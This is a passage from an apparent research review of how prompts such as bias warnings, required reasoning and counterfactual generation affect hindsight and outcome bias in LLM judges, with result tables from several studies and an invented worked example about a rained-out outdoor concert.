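| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Lessons drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second-pass audit of failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction removed nearly three quarters of the harmful changes but also three fifths of the helpful ones, so it mostly made the judge give less weight to earlier verdicts. It may still be worthwhile, since only about a third of the helpful changes in the wider study came from better investigation. The evidence checklist, which required more work but gave no warning about earlier verdicts, had little effect. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes, it had stated the right conclusion in its own words and then overruled it. A judge could also write a list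 of alternatives and then disregard it.

*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a reminder about bias also reduced six biases in two older judge models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whereas telling the models to give the answers they thought other people would give did not.

### More reasoning and more judges

Asking judges to reason, without also giving a warning or asking for alternatives, has had mixed results. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested several strategies on five judges that chose between two answers. One strategy required step-by-step analysis. Another combined this analysis with scores on five criteria, ran the prompt twice with the answers in opposite orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed.

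The table gives the change in agreement with the reference verdicts, in percentage points. MT-Bench contains ordinary conversations that people have judged. LLMBar contains pairs of answers in which one is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

| Judge | Reasoning, MT-Bench | Combined, MT-Bench | Reasoning, LLMBar | Combined, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.3 | +11.5 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
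| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 | +7.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +4.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +0.7 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

Reasoning never lowered agreement, but only Claude's agreement rose substantially. The combined strategy gave the best results on MT-Bench but seriously reduced agreement on LLMBar, probably because swapping the order of the answers turns a correct verdict into a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes after the swap. Swapping alone lowered GPT-4o's agreement on LLMBar by 11.1 points. A counterfactual-generation prompt could also lower agreement by making a judge's verdicts less certain in clear cases.

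*Judging with Many Minds*, a 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues that Soumik cites, found that adding perspectives can amplify some biases when several models judge together, including by debate. This is a reason to be careful about assigning a different model to argue for each possible outcome. If all the models have read that the patient died, their discussion could strengthen a bias they share.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested reasoning and a warning separately on judges that saw an earlier score. For one summary, a low earlier score and its notes lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points out of 5. The reduction was 0.63 when GPT-4.1 had to analyse each criterion first, and 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard the earlier score. The warning raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.82 to 4.04 when it saw the earlier score, but raised it slightly more when it did not, so the gap remained.

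The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to sort company messages into three categories. A false earlier label reduced accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and had no measurable effect with it. When the model had to reason, the false label still reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. Requiring reasoning also lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.0% when there was no earlier label.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from prompting in a study of six simplified Polish criminal cases. GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt about 0.4 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10 when the incriminating evidence came last. Telling it to act as a legal expert or to take its time made no significant difference. Telling it to be ready to justify its verdict roughly doubled this order effect, but it had to answer with a single number, so it never wrote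 a justification. The older GPT-4o had a larger order effect, about 1.5 points, and telling it to take its time reduced this by 0.32 points.

The order effect also complicates counterfactual generation. An outcome usually comes at the end of a case file, where its position alone may give it extra weight. If the judge then writes two paragraphs about how things could have gone better, those paragraphs come last instead. The grade might rise because of their position, regardless of their content. A fair test could include a control prompt that puts neutral text of equal length in the same place.

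### Which studies can separate the effects

The table shows which of the three effects each study tested with a prompt or setting of its own.

| Study | Task | Reasoning | Warning | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Finding a rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Grading and sorting | Yes | Yes | No |
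| Brown and colleagues | Judging agents' work | Partly, through a checklist | Yes | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Choosing an answer | Only with a mention of bias | Yes | No |
| Soumik | Choosing an answer | Yes | No | No |

Only the forecasting study compares all three, and it found no significant benefit from any of the relevant prompts. Alternatives had their best result in the number game, but that study did not include a warning for comparison. None of the judge studies tests alternatives. A proper test on judges would need a warning-only prompt as well as the reasoning control, because "describe how this could have ended differently" is a fairly obvious hint to a model trained on text about hindsight bias.

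### An illustration: rain on Saturday

The following case and its possible answers are invented to illustrate how the prompts could help or mislead.

> Dana is organising an outdoor concert for Saturday. On Thursday, a reliable forecast gives a 10% chance of rain. Rain would cost her £15,000 in refunds, and hiring a marquee for £4,000 would prevent this. In her notes, she compares the £4,000 with an expected loss of £1,500. She decides on Thursday not to hire the marquee, although she could have waited for Friday's forecast and still booked it. On Saturday it rains, and she pays £15,000 in refunds.

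The decision was reasonable, because 10% of £15,000 is £1,500, much less than the price of the marquee. Dana deserves some criticism for not waiting until Friday, but she would deserve it just as much if Saturday had been dry.

A plain prompt might read:

> Rate the quality of Dana's decision from 1 to 10 and explain your rating in one sentence.

A judge could show bias and give a 4 because Dana "failed to prepare for rain", or it could carefully do the sum and give an 8, and nothing in the prompt steers it towards either score.

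**Two other outcomes.** A counterfactual-generation prompt might read:

> Before rating the decision, describe two other ways Saturday could have gone after the same decision. Give a reason from the file for each. Then rate the quality of Dana's decision from 1 to 10.

Generating alternatives could help by making the judge look at the forecast again. The obvious alternative is a dry Saturday, which had a 90% chance according to the file, and a judge that has just written this down may be less likely to call the rain foreseeable.

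The second alternative is more of a problem because the file mentions only rain and no rain. The judge might split the dry day into a sunny one and a cloudy one. If it then treats the three outcomes as equally likely, it gives rain a probability of one third. The expected loss becomes £5,000, which is more than the marquee costs, so a sound decision looks like a mistake. The same happens at any probability of rain above about 27% (4,000 ÷ 15,000).

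Or the judge might generate a dramatic outcome that the file gives no reason to expect, such as a storm that brings down the stage. After describing injured spectators, it may rate Dana as reckless. It might also answer that she could have hired the marquee, which is a different decision and gives a reason to blame her. The words "after the same decision" and "from the file" should discourage these answers. Also instructing the judge to give each outcome the probability stated in the file would correct the equal-weights mistake.

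After a dry Saturday, the same prompt should make the judge write about rain, which may lower its mark. If two paragraphs about sunshine raise the mark after a rainy Saturday to 9, and one paragraph about rain lowers the mark after a dry Saturday to 7, the prompt has reversed the bias instead of removing it.

**Competing hypotheses.** As in the freezer example, this version concerns the decision and not the event:

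> Consider three explanations of Dana's choice: she weighed the risk, she took a careless gamble, or she ignored the risk. For each explanation, score every fact in the file 0 if it fits, 1 if it counts against the explanation and 2 if it counts strongly against it. Drop any fact that fits all three equally well. Then rate the quality of her decision from 1 to 10.

A good answer could include these rows:

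| Fact | Weighed the risk | Careless gamble | Ignored the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her notes compare £4,000 with £1,500 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| She did not wait for Friday's forecast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It rained on Saturday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The matrix includes the fair criticism about Friday's forecast and gives the rain no weight. But the totals tie a sensible choice with a careless one, even though the sum in Dana's notes should count for much more than her failure to wait a day. If hindsight bias also leads the judge to write 1 for the rain under "weighed the risk", that single cell changes the totals to 2, 1 and 2, and "careless gamble" wins because of the outcome.
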